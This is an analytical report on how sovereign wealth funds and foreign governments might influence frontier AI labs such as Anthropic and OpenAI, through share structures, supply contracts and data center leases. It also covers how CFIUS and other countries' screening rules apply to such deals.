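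Anthropic published an investors' rights agreement with its stock market filing in October 2026, one of 33 exhibits according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish its agreements with MGX, so outsiders know much less about what MGX got from OpenAI.

### Who chooses the directors

The public offering ended the investors' separate seat. Anthropic now has five classes of stock, and the two that matter most for control consist of a single share each:

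| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
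| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' share has a majority of the general vote, so the founders can fill all three of those seats. Anthropic's filing warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

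MGX's shares are probably Class A, because Class N is mainly for business partners. Excluding the nonvoting shares of Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund, there are roughly 9 billion Class A shares. If MGX's 206 million shares are Class A, they would make up 2.3 percent of that total and carry a little over 1 percent of the general vote.

That vote could matter in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, the share follows the split among Class A holders. The share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, but gradually, because the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

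The trust would still elect the majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Under the charter in force before the offering, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A fund that wanted a copy of Anthropic's model weights installed in Abu Dhabi would have had to persuade the company, and the trust would have had time to intervene through its directors.

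It is less clear how firmly the trust is protected from other insiders. In October *The Wall Street Journal* criticized the secrecy of the trust's rules in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic published the trust agreement a few days later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a body for AI safety. So the structure does more to keep outside investors from taking control than to guarantee any particular safety policy.

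Outside investors still have one legal tool, a shareholder lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors don't. In a listed company, the plaintiffs need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth of them, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so all of these funds presumably qualify. But Delaware courts defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, so a fund would have little chance of using such a suit to force or stop the release of a model.

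OpenAI gives outside shareholders even less say over its board. When it reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint all of its directors and remove them at any time. Microsoft received about 27 percent without that power. The foundation's safety committee can require changes before a model's release or halt the release. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Doubling its stake in OpenAI would therefore not let MGX overrule a decision to hold back a model.

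### Dario Amodei's memo on Gulf money

These rules limit what shareholders can decide, but an investor may not need votes to influence a lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed this problem in a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, in which he said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. A year earlier, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in the company.

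He argued for taking the money, saying that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about that. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

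Amodei still opposed large AI clusters in the Gulf because they could give authoritarian governments direct power over the technology, but he wanted to sell shares as a purely financial investment. He worried that a fund's implied promise to invest in later rounds would give it "soft power" and make its other requests harder to refuse. He also worried that the largest sums might be available only to companies that agreed to such requests. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, then refuse if an investor tried to add any.

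The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's next round that September, as did GIC (Anthropic, 2025). MGX also became a shareholder and by February 2026 was helping to lead a round.

The usual reply to Amodei's worry is that the funds' stakes are small. GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), but its $4.5 billion is only about 3 percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count. Other investors can replace that much money, so a fund's threat not to invest gives it little leverage. The funds also come from different states that compete for shares. If Abu Dhabi set a political condition, Anthropic could turn to Singapore or to American pension funds.

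Anthropic also raised money by going public. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, according to Anthropic (2026), mostly to buyers who had no chance to negotiate special terms. Zinner estimates that Anthropic keeps about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale to suppliers. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion already on hand, so the company now has roughly $250 billion. About $71 billion of its computing and other commitments come due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. So for the next year or so, no sovereign fund can threaten Anthropic's survival by withholding money.

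That protection could weaken. Anthropic's commitments over the coming years total about $900 billion, more than three times its cash, and it depends on revenue or new investors for the rest. If its growth stalled and its share price fell, a fund willing to invest a large sum quickly would be in a much stronger bargaining position. Amodei also worries about a gradual change in what a company is willing to say, which could happen without an explicit threat. The public record contains no clear case of a sovereign fund changing a lab's training, release or security policy, but quiet influence would leave little evidence.

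The best-known case of influence without votes is Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft then received an observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

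Microsoft could make that offer because it had the computing power to run a lab and a license to OpenAI's technology. Its shares alone would not have been enough. Amazon and Google have a similar relationship with Anthropic. They own 28 percent of the company without a vote, but they also rent it chips, and sales through their clouds and Microsoft's brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to the prospectus, cloud companies may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Zinner adds that supply contracts give these companies rights their shares do not, but that this does not show they have used those rights to apply pressure.

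A government that wanted influence like Microsoft's would therefore have to supply something besides money. Abu Dhabi comes closest with OpenAI, since MGX owns shares in the lab and G42 probably owns the chips the lab will use at Stargate UAE.

### Backing several labs at once

A fund that invests in rival labs can more believably threaten to sit out a lab's next funding round. If MGX owned only Anthropic shares, withholding money could hurt its own investment. Because it also owns part of OpenAI and xAI, it might recover some of the loss if Anthropic's customers moved to those labs. Such a fund can also compare what each lab offers and ask one to match another, for example by promising computing time to local users.

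A fund that spreads its money across labs loses some access to information. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman stated that investors with ongoing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. A fund that wants to hold stakes in every leading lab will probably have to accept a passive role in each. Each stake will also be smaller than if the fund had put the same money into one lab.

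The labs can also see that a fund buying stakes in three competitors is betting on the whole industry, and that pulling out of one lab would leave that bet incomplete. MGX told Bloomberg that investing in several Anthropic rounds had helped it keep an attractive average price. An investor focused on price would need a strong political reason to sell at a bad time or miss a round. On balance, backing several labs probably helps a fund bargain for commercial favors but weakens its influence over how any one lab trains or releases models.

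In theory, a fund with shares in every leading lab could favor caution. When one lab delays a model and customers switch to a rival, the fund loses less than other shareholders because it also owns part of the rival. It might also want all the labs to spend less on racing each other. With 1 or 2 percent of each company, however, it could do little more than express that preference, and competition law would limit any attempt to coordinate them.

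### Sovereign funds in other industries

State funds have owned shares in listed companies for decades. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial institutions. It measured how much the share price moved around each announcement beyond what the wider market would predict, which is called the "abnormal return".

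Share prices rose after both kinds of purchase, but by 2.67 percentage points less when the buyer was a comparable sovereign fund. For a company worth $10 billion, that difference is $267 million. Over the next three years, companies that sovereign funds bought into also had weaker profitability and sales growth than the comparison group. The gap in price gains was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and colleagues concluded that political influence lowers a company's value.

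That conclusion fits the pattern, though other explanations are possible. A fund might ask for a board seat mainly at companies that are already in trouble. Share prices also reflect what investors expect a fund to do, and they can't show whether it interfered. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*, looked more directly at later events and found that many companies had dealings or changes that suggested the fund was monitoring or influencing them.

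For AI labs, the 2015 study's most useful finding is the link with board seats and large stakes, since the sovereign funds invested in Anthropic appear to have neither. The study can't show whether state ownership makes a company safer, because a fund that persuaded a lab to delay a dangerous model might lower the lab's share price but still benefit the public.

A fund can get its way with a minority stake if the voting rules favor it, as Qatar showed in 2012. That February the commodity trader Glencore proposed to merge with Xstrata, a mining company in which it owned about 34 percent, by giving 2.8 of its own shares for each Xstrata share. The plan needed 75 percent of the votes cast, and Glencore could not vote its own stake. A quarter of the remaining shares, or about 16.5 percent of the company, could therefore block the merger even if all the other shareholders voted.

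Qatar's fund built a stake of about 12 percent and in June demanded 3.25 shares instead of 2.8. The stake carried 18 percent of the eligible votes, enough to block the merger alone if turnout fell below about 73 percent. Several other shareholders also thought the price was too low. In September, shortly before the scheduled vote, Glencore raised its offer by 9 percent to 3.05. In return, it wanted its own chief executive, Ivan Glasenberg, to run the combined company instead of Xstrata's Mick Davis, as originally planned. Qatar accepted in November and the merger went through.

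Qatar used its position mainly to get a better price, as any private investor might have done. Its power also depended on a rule that kept the largest shareholder from voting. At Anthropic, the founders can vote their shares, and they have more votes than all other shareholders combined. They wanted this majority partly to protect themselves from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

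### Golden shares

Some governments get vetoes without buying much of a company. A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions, however little the share is worth. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. President Trump could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and he made the golden share one of the conditions of his approval.

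The share lets the president appoint one director. The company also needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut promised investments or, with some exceptions, close plants. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would use its rights to block it, *The Wall Street Journal* reported.

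Two months after the U.S. Steel deal, the government took a much larger financial stake in the chipmaker Intel but got far less formal control. It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company, using grant money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over.

| | Sovereign funds in Anthropic | US government in Intel | US government in U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | About 1% (GIC); at least 1.5% (MGX) | 9.9% | None |
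| What it gave | More than $4.5 billion from GIC | $8.9 billion in promised grants | Approval of the takeover |
| Board seat | None known | None | One director |
| Vetoes | None known | None | Plant closures, moving jobs or headquarters, investment cuts |

The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which strengthened the existing management. However, the government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. If the market price is above $20, that purchase would cost the other shareholders money, so the term discourages Intel from selling the factories but doesn't forbid it.

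A government with a passive stake in a company can still put pressure on it by other means. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, relying on the power of the presidency rather than any shares. He dropped the demand after they met.

A golden share in a frontier lab could require the company to get the government's consent before publishing its weights, moving them abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Like a host's powers over a data center, most of these rights would let the government block the company's actions. The share would also come with a director, who could argue for more safety testing but would need a majority of the board to require it.

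The US government also has less need for a golden share in an American lab than it had at U.S. Steel, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed. A golden share would give the government a clearer contractual basis for some decisions and might survive a change in export law. A foreign government would find one much harder to get, because it has no takeover to approve and Washington could object to the terms.

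## How governments screen and limit foreign investment in AI companies

A foreign government that asked an American lab for a golden share, or even a board seat, would probably have to go through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). This group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can approve a deal, attach conditions or ask the president to block it. If the parties never notified CFIUS of a deal, it can review the deal years after closing, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

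Congress wrote the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) into law in 2007, after a political fight over Dubai Ports World's purchase of American port operations. In 2018, Congress extended the committee's powers to cover many purchases of small stakes in companies.

### Control and smaller stakes

The federal regulations, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, define control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. They set no minimum ownership percentage. Control can come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together. Important matters include moving research facilities, approving the budget, ending major contracts and setting policy on confidential technical information. A foreign investor that could set an AI lab's rules for protecting its model weights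 would therefore have control, even with a tiny stake.

CFIUS can also review some investments that don't give the investor control if the company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* covers such an investment only if it gives the investor access to important non-public technical information, a board seat or observer role, or a say, other than by voting its shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt, but Gulf and Singaporean funds are not.

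The regulations include worked examples, some of them in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.304*. Applied to a company with sensitive technology, they come out like this:

| What the foreign investor gets | Control? | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of the votes, bought on the open market as a passive investment | No | No |
| 4% and a board observer | No | Yes |
| Another 5% for that same investor a year later, with no new rights | No | No |
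| 13% and one of seven board seats | No | Yes |
| 20% with a binding promise to stay passive | No | Not unless it gets other rights |
| 7% and the right to end the company's major contracts | Yes | Yes |
| 9% and a veto over firing senior executives | Yes | Yes |

A frontier lab may not have "critical technologies", a term that mostly means items on export control lists. In November 2026 the Commerce Department removed the classification it had created for model weights. CFIUS's rules might still cover a lab because it has other controlled technology, such as hacking tools, or holds health or location data on more than a million people. But the rule on technical information covers only details of critical infrastructure and what someone needs to make a critical technology. If weights are not a critical technology, an investor could perhaps learn a lab's training methods without triggering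 a review, though a board seat would still trigger one. The Commerce Department can therefore widen or narrow CFIUS's reach by changing its export control lists.

### When a government-owned investor must file

Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but many companies file because CFIUS seldom reopens a deal it has cleared. *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* (eCFR) requires companies to file at least 30 days before closing in two situations.

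eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets two thresholds for state investors. Filing is mandatory if a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the buyer and the buyer acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive company. If a government owns 75 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of the buyer, the holding company is the buyer's parent. The regulation treats a parent as owning the whole buyer, so the government's interest is 75 percent. If the holding company owned only 49 percent, it would not be a parent. The government's interest would then be 0.75 × 0.49, or 36.75 percent, and the buyer would not have to file under this rule.

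MGX and GIC, with their small stakes in Anthropic, are nowhere near these limits, and non-voting shares do not count at all.

Filing is also mandatory, whoever owns the buyer, if the investment gives the buyer control or one of the lesser rights and the company makes a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the buyer's country. Most exceptions to export licensing don't remove this requirement, but one for countries in Group A:5 does. The UAE joined that group in July 2026, so some Emirati investors may no longer have to file, although CFIUS could still review their deals.

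A government can further reduce scrutiny of its investment by putting money into a fund that Americans manage. In one example in the regulations (eCFR), a foreign investor in such a fund sits on the fund's advisory board. The investor's indirect stake in a sensitive company is still outside review because the investor gets no technical information from the company, no rights on its board and no say in its decisions.

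### What a passive investor gives up

An investor with 10 percent of the votes or less can avoid a control review if it is purely passive. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment* requires that the investor have no rights that would amount to control and none of the access or board rights that bring smaller stakes under review. The investor must also have no purpose besides passive investment and do nothing inconsistent with that purpose.

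CFIUS can check an investor's rights by reading the contracts, but the investor's purpose and conduct are much harder to verify. For example, if the head of a state fund phoned a lab's chief executive to recommend a site for the lab's next data center, the fund would arguably no longer be passive, but the call would not appear in any filing.

A passive investor may keep its voting rights and buy more shares. In the table's example, CFIUS had finished reviewing the investor's 4 percent stake, including the board observer, before the investor bought another 5 percent. The second purchase more than doubled the stake but brought no new rights, so it was not subject to review. Dario Amodei's worry about Gulf money was mainly about later purchases like this one.

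### How CFIUS writes and polices conditions

When CFIUS thinks it can reduce a risk without blocking the deal, it negotiates a mitigation agreement with the parties. The agreement might bar the investor from source code and laboratories, require a government-approved security officer, or keep certain data in the United States. The company reports on its compliance, often with an outside auditor, and officials can visit. The maximum fine for a breach is at least $5 million and can be as high as the value of the deal. The largest fine so far is $60 million, which T-Mobile paid in 2024 after it failed to prevent or promptly report unauthorized access to sensitive data.

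CFIUS used conditions sparingly in 2025. It handled 347 filings and adopted conditions for 25 of the 207 full-length filings, according to Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official figures. It signed 15 mitigation agreements and ended 23 older ones. Site visits fell by nearly half, and the committee disclosed no fines. But the parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or proposed ones they would not accept, and the president prohibited two.

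Some of the decline reflects policy. In February 2025 President Trump called for conditions that companies can complete by a set date, instead of permanent and expensive monitoring. This works for a condition such as giving up a board seat, but it fits AI labs less well because they produce new secrets with every model, and keeping an investor away from those secrets takes continuing supervision.

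### The fast track for trusted investors

The administration also wants faster approval for investors it trusts. The Treasury announced a fast track, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025. It is meant for investors from allied and partner countries who can show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Investors would answer a standard questionnaire about their structure and activities before they had a deal to file. CFIUS would still review each deal, but it would already have some of the information it needs.

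The Treasury piloted a fast-track program for foreign investment with a few frequent filers in the second half of 2025 (Gibson Dunn, 2026). In February 2026 it asked for comments on 15 eligibility criteria, including relationships with China, Russia and other adversaries (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The program has not opened for general use, but in September an official said it should start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026).

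Gulf funds would benefit if they qualified. Emirati investors filed 18 full-length notices in 2025, behind only Chinese and Japanese investors. The criteria on adversaries could give the funds another reason to cut ties with China, as G42 did to get chips.

### Cerebras and Rain AI

Two Gulf investments in American chip designers had opposite outcomes. Cerebras, a California company that makes AI chips, applied for a stock market listing in September 2024. Its filing showed that G42 owned less than 5 percent of the company but had provided 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of new shares at $14.66 each and $1.43 billion of computers and services.

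The two companies had notified CFIUS of the share purchase. They then made the shares non-voting and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that the committee no longer had jurisdiction. The unfinished review still delayed the listing. On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale.

Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made a Saudi fund sell its stake in Rain AI, a startup designing chips that imitate the brain. The fund, Prosperity7, is owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company Aramco and had led a $25 million funding round for Rain in early 2022. According to the report, the buyer was Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor. Sam Altman was an early investor in Rain, and OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of its chips. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so neither its reasons nor the sale price is public.

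It is therefore risky to infer a rule from the different outcomes. G42's small stake in Cerebras took months to clear review, but its orders gave it far more power over the company. A customer that provides 87 percent of a company's revenue can influence which products it develops without owning any shares, and reviewing a share purchase does not make the company less dependent on that customer.

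### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, applies to all buyers, including British ones. A buyer must get approval before its stake or voting rights in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors pass 25, 50 or 75 percent. A deal made without that approval is void. AI is one of the sectors, but the definition covers only companies whose AI work involves advanced robotics, cybersecurity, or identifying or tracking people, objects or events. In July 2025, the government proposed revising the sector definitions.

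Ministers can also call in a deal for a stake below 25 percent if it gives the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy, generally up to five years after the deal. They can review purchases of assets, including land, software and ideas, and licenses to use them. They used this power in July 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. CFIUS could not have reviewed a plain technology license like this one, because the United States handles such licenses through export controls.

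In the European Union, member states decide whether to block an investment, and the Commission can only give an opinion. The current regulation, from 2019, does not require them to screen investments. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a replacement that will require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive areas, including AI, semiconductors and critical infrastructure. It will also cover investments by foreign-controlled EU companies. But it will not apply until 18 months after entering into force, so the 2019 regulation still applies in December 2026. Both regulations cover investments that let the investor take an effective part in managing or controlling a company, not purely financial stakes.

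### China unwinds Meta's purchase of Manus

China has gone further than other governments in disregarding where a company is formally based. Manus, a developer of AI agents, began in Wuhan and Beijing, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo the deal.

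The one-sentence order gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reads as a sign that Beijing was looking beyond the corporate structure. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) similarly argues that regulators saw the technology, engineers and data as coming from China, regardless of where the company had moved.

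Beijing had considered other laws. Export controls and data rules could have restricted what Manus transferred, but could not reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have allowed a reversal, but the regulator would have needed to show evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning. The 2021 investment security rules let officials act quickly and without explanation.

These rules define control very broadly. A minority stake counts as control if it carries enough votes to materially influence decisions, and so does any other means of materially influencing a company's business decisions, personnel, finances or technology. In important sectors, an investor that would gain control must file before investing.

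The parties complied, and in August 2026 some of Manus's former investors, including Tencent, bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the American firm that was Manus's largest shareholder before Meta, did not take part. Manus also planned to delete data that some users had generated since the sale, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). TechNode reports that its founders are running it again. But selling the company back cannot erase what Meta's engineers learned in eight months, so a government that wants to protect know-how has to act before a deal closes.

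A Chinese regulation in force since July 1, 2026 tightens control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, according to The Financial Express' *China expands curbs on foreign deals, tech transfer after Meta-Manus block* (2026). It also lets Beijing punish companies from countries that restrict Chinese investment. Security review of outbound investment is now a separate regime, according to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*.

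The four systems differ most in who they cover and how they treat influence without shares:

| | Whose investments | Weakest influence it can reach | Influence through contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign | A board observer or technical access, in a sensitive company | Counts toward control, but usually only alongside an investment |
| Britain | Anyone's | Material influence over policy | Can count, and asset deals are reviewable too |
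| European Union | Foreign, and from 2027 at the earliest EU companies under foreign control | Effective participation in management or control | Depends on national law |
| China | Foreign | Material influence over business, staff, finances or technology | Counts |

### A 3 percent stake and a data center lease

Suppose a state fund owns 3 percent of an American lab. The shares give it no votes, no director or observer on the board, and no technical information. The fund also owns a data center in its own country, where the lab rents 30 percent of its computing.

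The shares alone do not give CFIUS authority to review the investment, because they carry neither control nor any of the lesser rights that would allow a review. The fund's stake also counts as zero under the mandatory filing rule, which is based on voting power.

The lease also seems to fall outside CFIUS's authority. CFIUS's property rules cover land in the United States that foreigners buy or rent, according to the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020). Here an American company is renting abroad. Some long-term leases count as takeovers, but only if the tenant runs the leased business "as if it were the owner", according to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.249 Transaction*. That rule is meant for a foreigner who leases an American business, whereas in this example the foreigner is the landlord and the leased site is not an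 American business.

The terms of the lease could change the answer. Suppose the lease required the fund's consent before the lab rented computing elsewhere, or let the fund approve the lab's security policy. Major contracts and policies on technical information are both on the list of important matters, and control can come from a contract. The 2018 law also covers changes in a foreign investor's rights that could give it control or one of the lesser rights. Because the fund already owns part of the lab, CFIUS would have a good argument that the lease had changed the fund's rights. That argument would be harder to make against a landlord with no shares in the lab.

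CFIUS could also act if the parties had moved a shareholder's powers into the lease to avoid review, because the law covers arrangements designed to evade it. According to GovInfo, this is one of four kinds of deal that Congress added to CFIUS's authority in 2018. Officials would need evidence that the parties meant to evade review, such as a draft in which the fund gave up a board seat and got the same powers as landlord. Splitting the roles of shareholder and landlord between state companies would do little to avoid review, since CFIUS considers whether investors are arms of the same government.

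An ordinary lease has no such clauses, so it escapes screening. The fund's influence then comes from its power over renewal. If the lab could not replace 30 percent of its computing before the lease ended, the fund could ask for something in return for renewing, such as an earlier launch in the fund's country or silence on export controls. No contract would mention the request. American chip licenses may cover the site, but they govern who receives and uses the chips, not what the fund asks of the lab.

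A British lab might get more protection. Britain's competition authority also uses the "material influence" test and has applied it to labs that depend on an investor's computers. In November 2024 it found that Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic and its cloud contract did not give Google material influence. In March 2025 it said that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but did not control it. A 3 percent stake with an ordinary lease looks more like Google's position. But if the fund bought the data center while a British lab was already renting there, ministers could call in the purchase of the building for review, because their powers extend to assets abroad that support activities in Britain.

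### Whether screening makes foreign stakes harmless

One argument that screening is strict enough is that funds give up influence over labs to avoid it. Nearly every formal means of influencing a lab, from an observer seat to a veto, can trigger a review, so a fund that wants a quick deal asks for none of them. G42 gave up voting rights in its new Cerebras shares and still waited months. The sovereign funds invested in Anthropic have no known board seats. A fund that hides its rights risks being forced to sell its stake years later. On this view, a state can make money from a lab but cannot get its secrets or direct its work, and export controls should address any remaining concerns about computing or chips.

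Critics can still object that screening targets the wrong kind of influence. A frontier lab needs a lot of money and large computing clusters, and a state can supply both without acquiring any right that CFIUS reviews. The later 5 percent example shows that more money alone does not restart a review. G42 had more influence over Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder, and the fund in the lease example has more influence as a landlord than as a shareholder. Screening may even encourage this, because a state that cannot get a board seat has a reason to seek influence through supply contracts.

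The defenders have the better argument about secrets and formal control, but the critics have the better one about influence. How much this gap in screening matters depends on the lab's alternatives. A lab with $250 billion in cash and several suppliers can refuse a request from the host of its computing, while a lab short of both may not be able to. CFIUS reviews a deal when the parties make it, but the lab's alternatives can disappear years later. Governments could reduce the gap without banning anything by requiring labs to report when one foreign state both owns their shares and provides more than, say, a tenth of their computing. Officials would then know about the dependence before the lease came up for renewal.

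## Who depends on whom once the data center is built

A state that rents computing to a foreign lab also depends on that lab. If the lab left, the state would have a building full of aging chips and might not find another customer. Economists have studied this kind of mutual dependence since the 1970s, mostly in the oil industry.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how power moves from a foreign company to the host country after the company invests. At first the company can choose among several countries, and it has money and skills that the host lacks, so the host offers low taxes and other favors. Once the company has drilled wells and built pipelines, it can't take them away, so the host can raise taxes, demand a share of the business or take all of it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original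 terms go out of date.

The change speeds up when the investment is more profitable than anyone expected, because the host sees large sums going abroad. It also speeds up as local firms learn the business, because the host then needs the foreigners less (Eden, Lenway and Schuler 2004, *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, gives both reasons). Governments start asking, "What have you done for me lately?", a phrase that *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) takes from Vernon's last book.

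Saudi Arabia took almost fifty years to gain full ownership of Aramco. The kingdom granted the oil concession in 1933, before anyone had found oil there. In 1950 Aramco agreed to split its profits equally with the king, which raised his income for that year from $60 million to $90 million, according to Time. In 1972 Gulf producers negotiated the right to buy 25 percent of their oil concessions, rising to 51 percent by 1983. They would pay book value with some allowance for inflation, but nothing for the oil the companies would no longer sell, according to the magazine Resources. Saudi Arabia soon moved beyond those terms, owning 60 percent of Aramco by 1974 and all of it by 1980, according to the Saudi Gazette.

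Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, writing on VoxEU, counted 73 nationalizations of foreign oil companies between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s. Governments were more likely to seize a company when oil prices were high and when few institutions could restrain the ruler. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin argue that governments do this instead of just taxing the company more when prices rise because no outside court can hold a government to a tax agreement. The agreement lasts only as long as the government expects to gain more from the company's future work than from taking its assets now, and a high oil price makes the assets more tempting.

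Nationalizations almost stopped in the 1980s. Andersson says this seems to contradict Vernon, since host countries should have been getting better at running the companies themselves. Lower oil prices explain some of the decline, and there were presumably fewer foreign companies left to seize by then.

The theory also works poorly for factories. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived, because the carmakers wanted access to its market. Once they were there, local suppliers came to depend on them, and the government hoped for more technology. A study of India between 1973 and 1985 found that foreign companies with more advanced technology were better at protecting their original terms. Eden and colleagues conclude that a company can keep its position by supplying a stream of new investments, so that the host always has further investment to lose.

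Allies also help a foreign investor. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing.

### Why chips make a poor hostage

Unlike an oil field, a data center does not keep most of its value while a government and a company argue over it. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost. Operators replace this equipment every three to six years.

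Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which $8 billion is for equipment that loses its value evenly over four years. The other $2 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling that last 15 years. A host that seized the site after three years would get equipment worth $2 billion and buildings worth $1.6 billion, or just over a third of the original cost.

The four-year figure is uncertain. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that chips may wear out or become outdated much sooner than companies assume in their accounts. Nvidia replies that owners can resell old chips or use them for inference and scientific computing. If Nvidia is right, a seized data center would be worth more, though its value would still fall much faster than an oil field's.

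To keep the site competitive, the host would have to buy new chips, and the supplier state could refuse to license them or, for Emirati ministries, withdraw their exemption. The host would also lose the operator's software updates and engineers. The UAE would struggle to replace the engineers, because only about 15 percent of its AI specialists studied in the country, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. The figure is over 50 percent for Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent for the United States.

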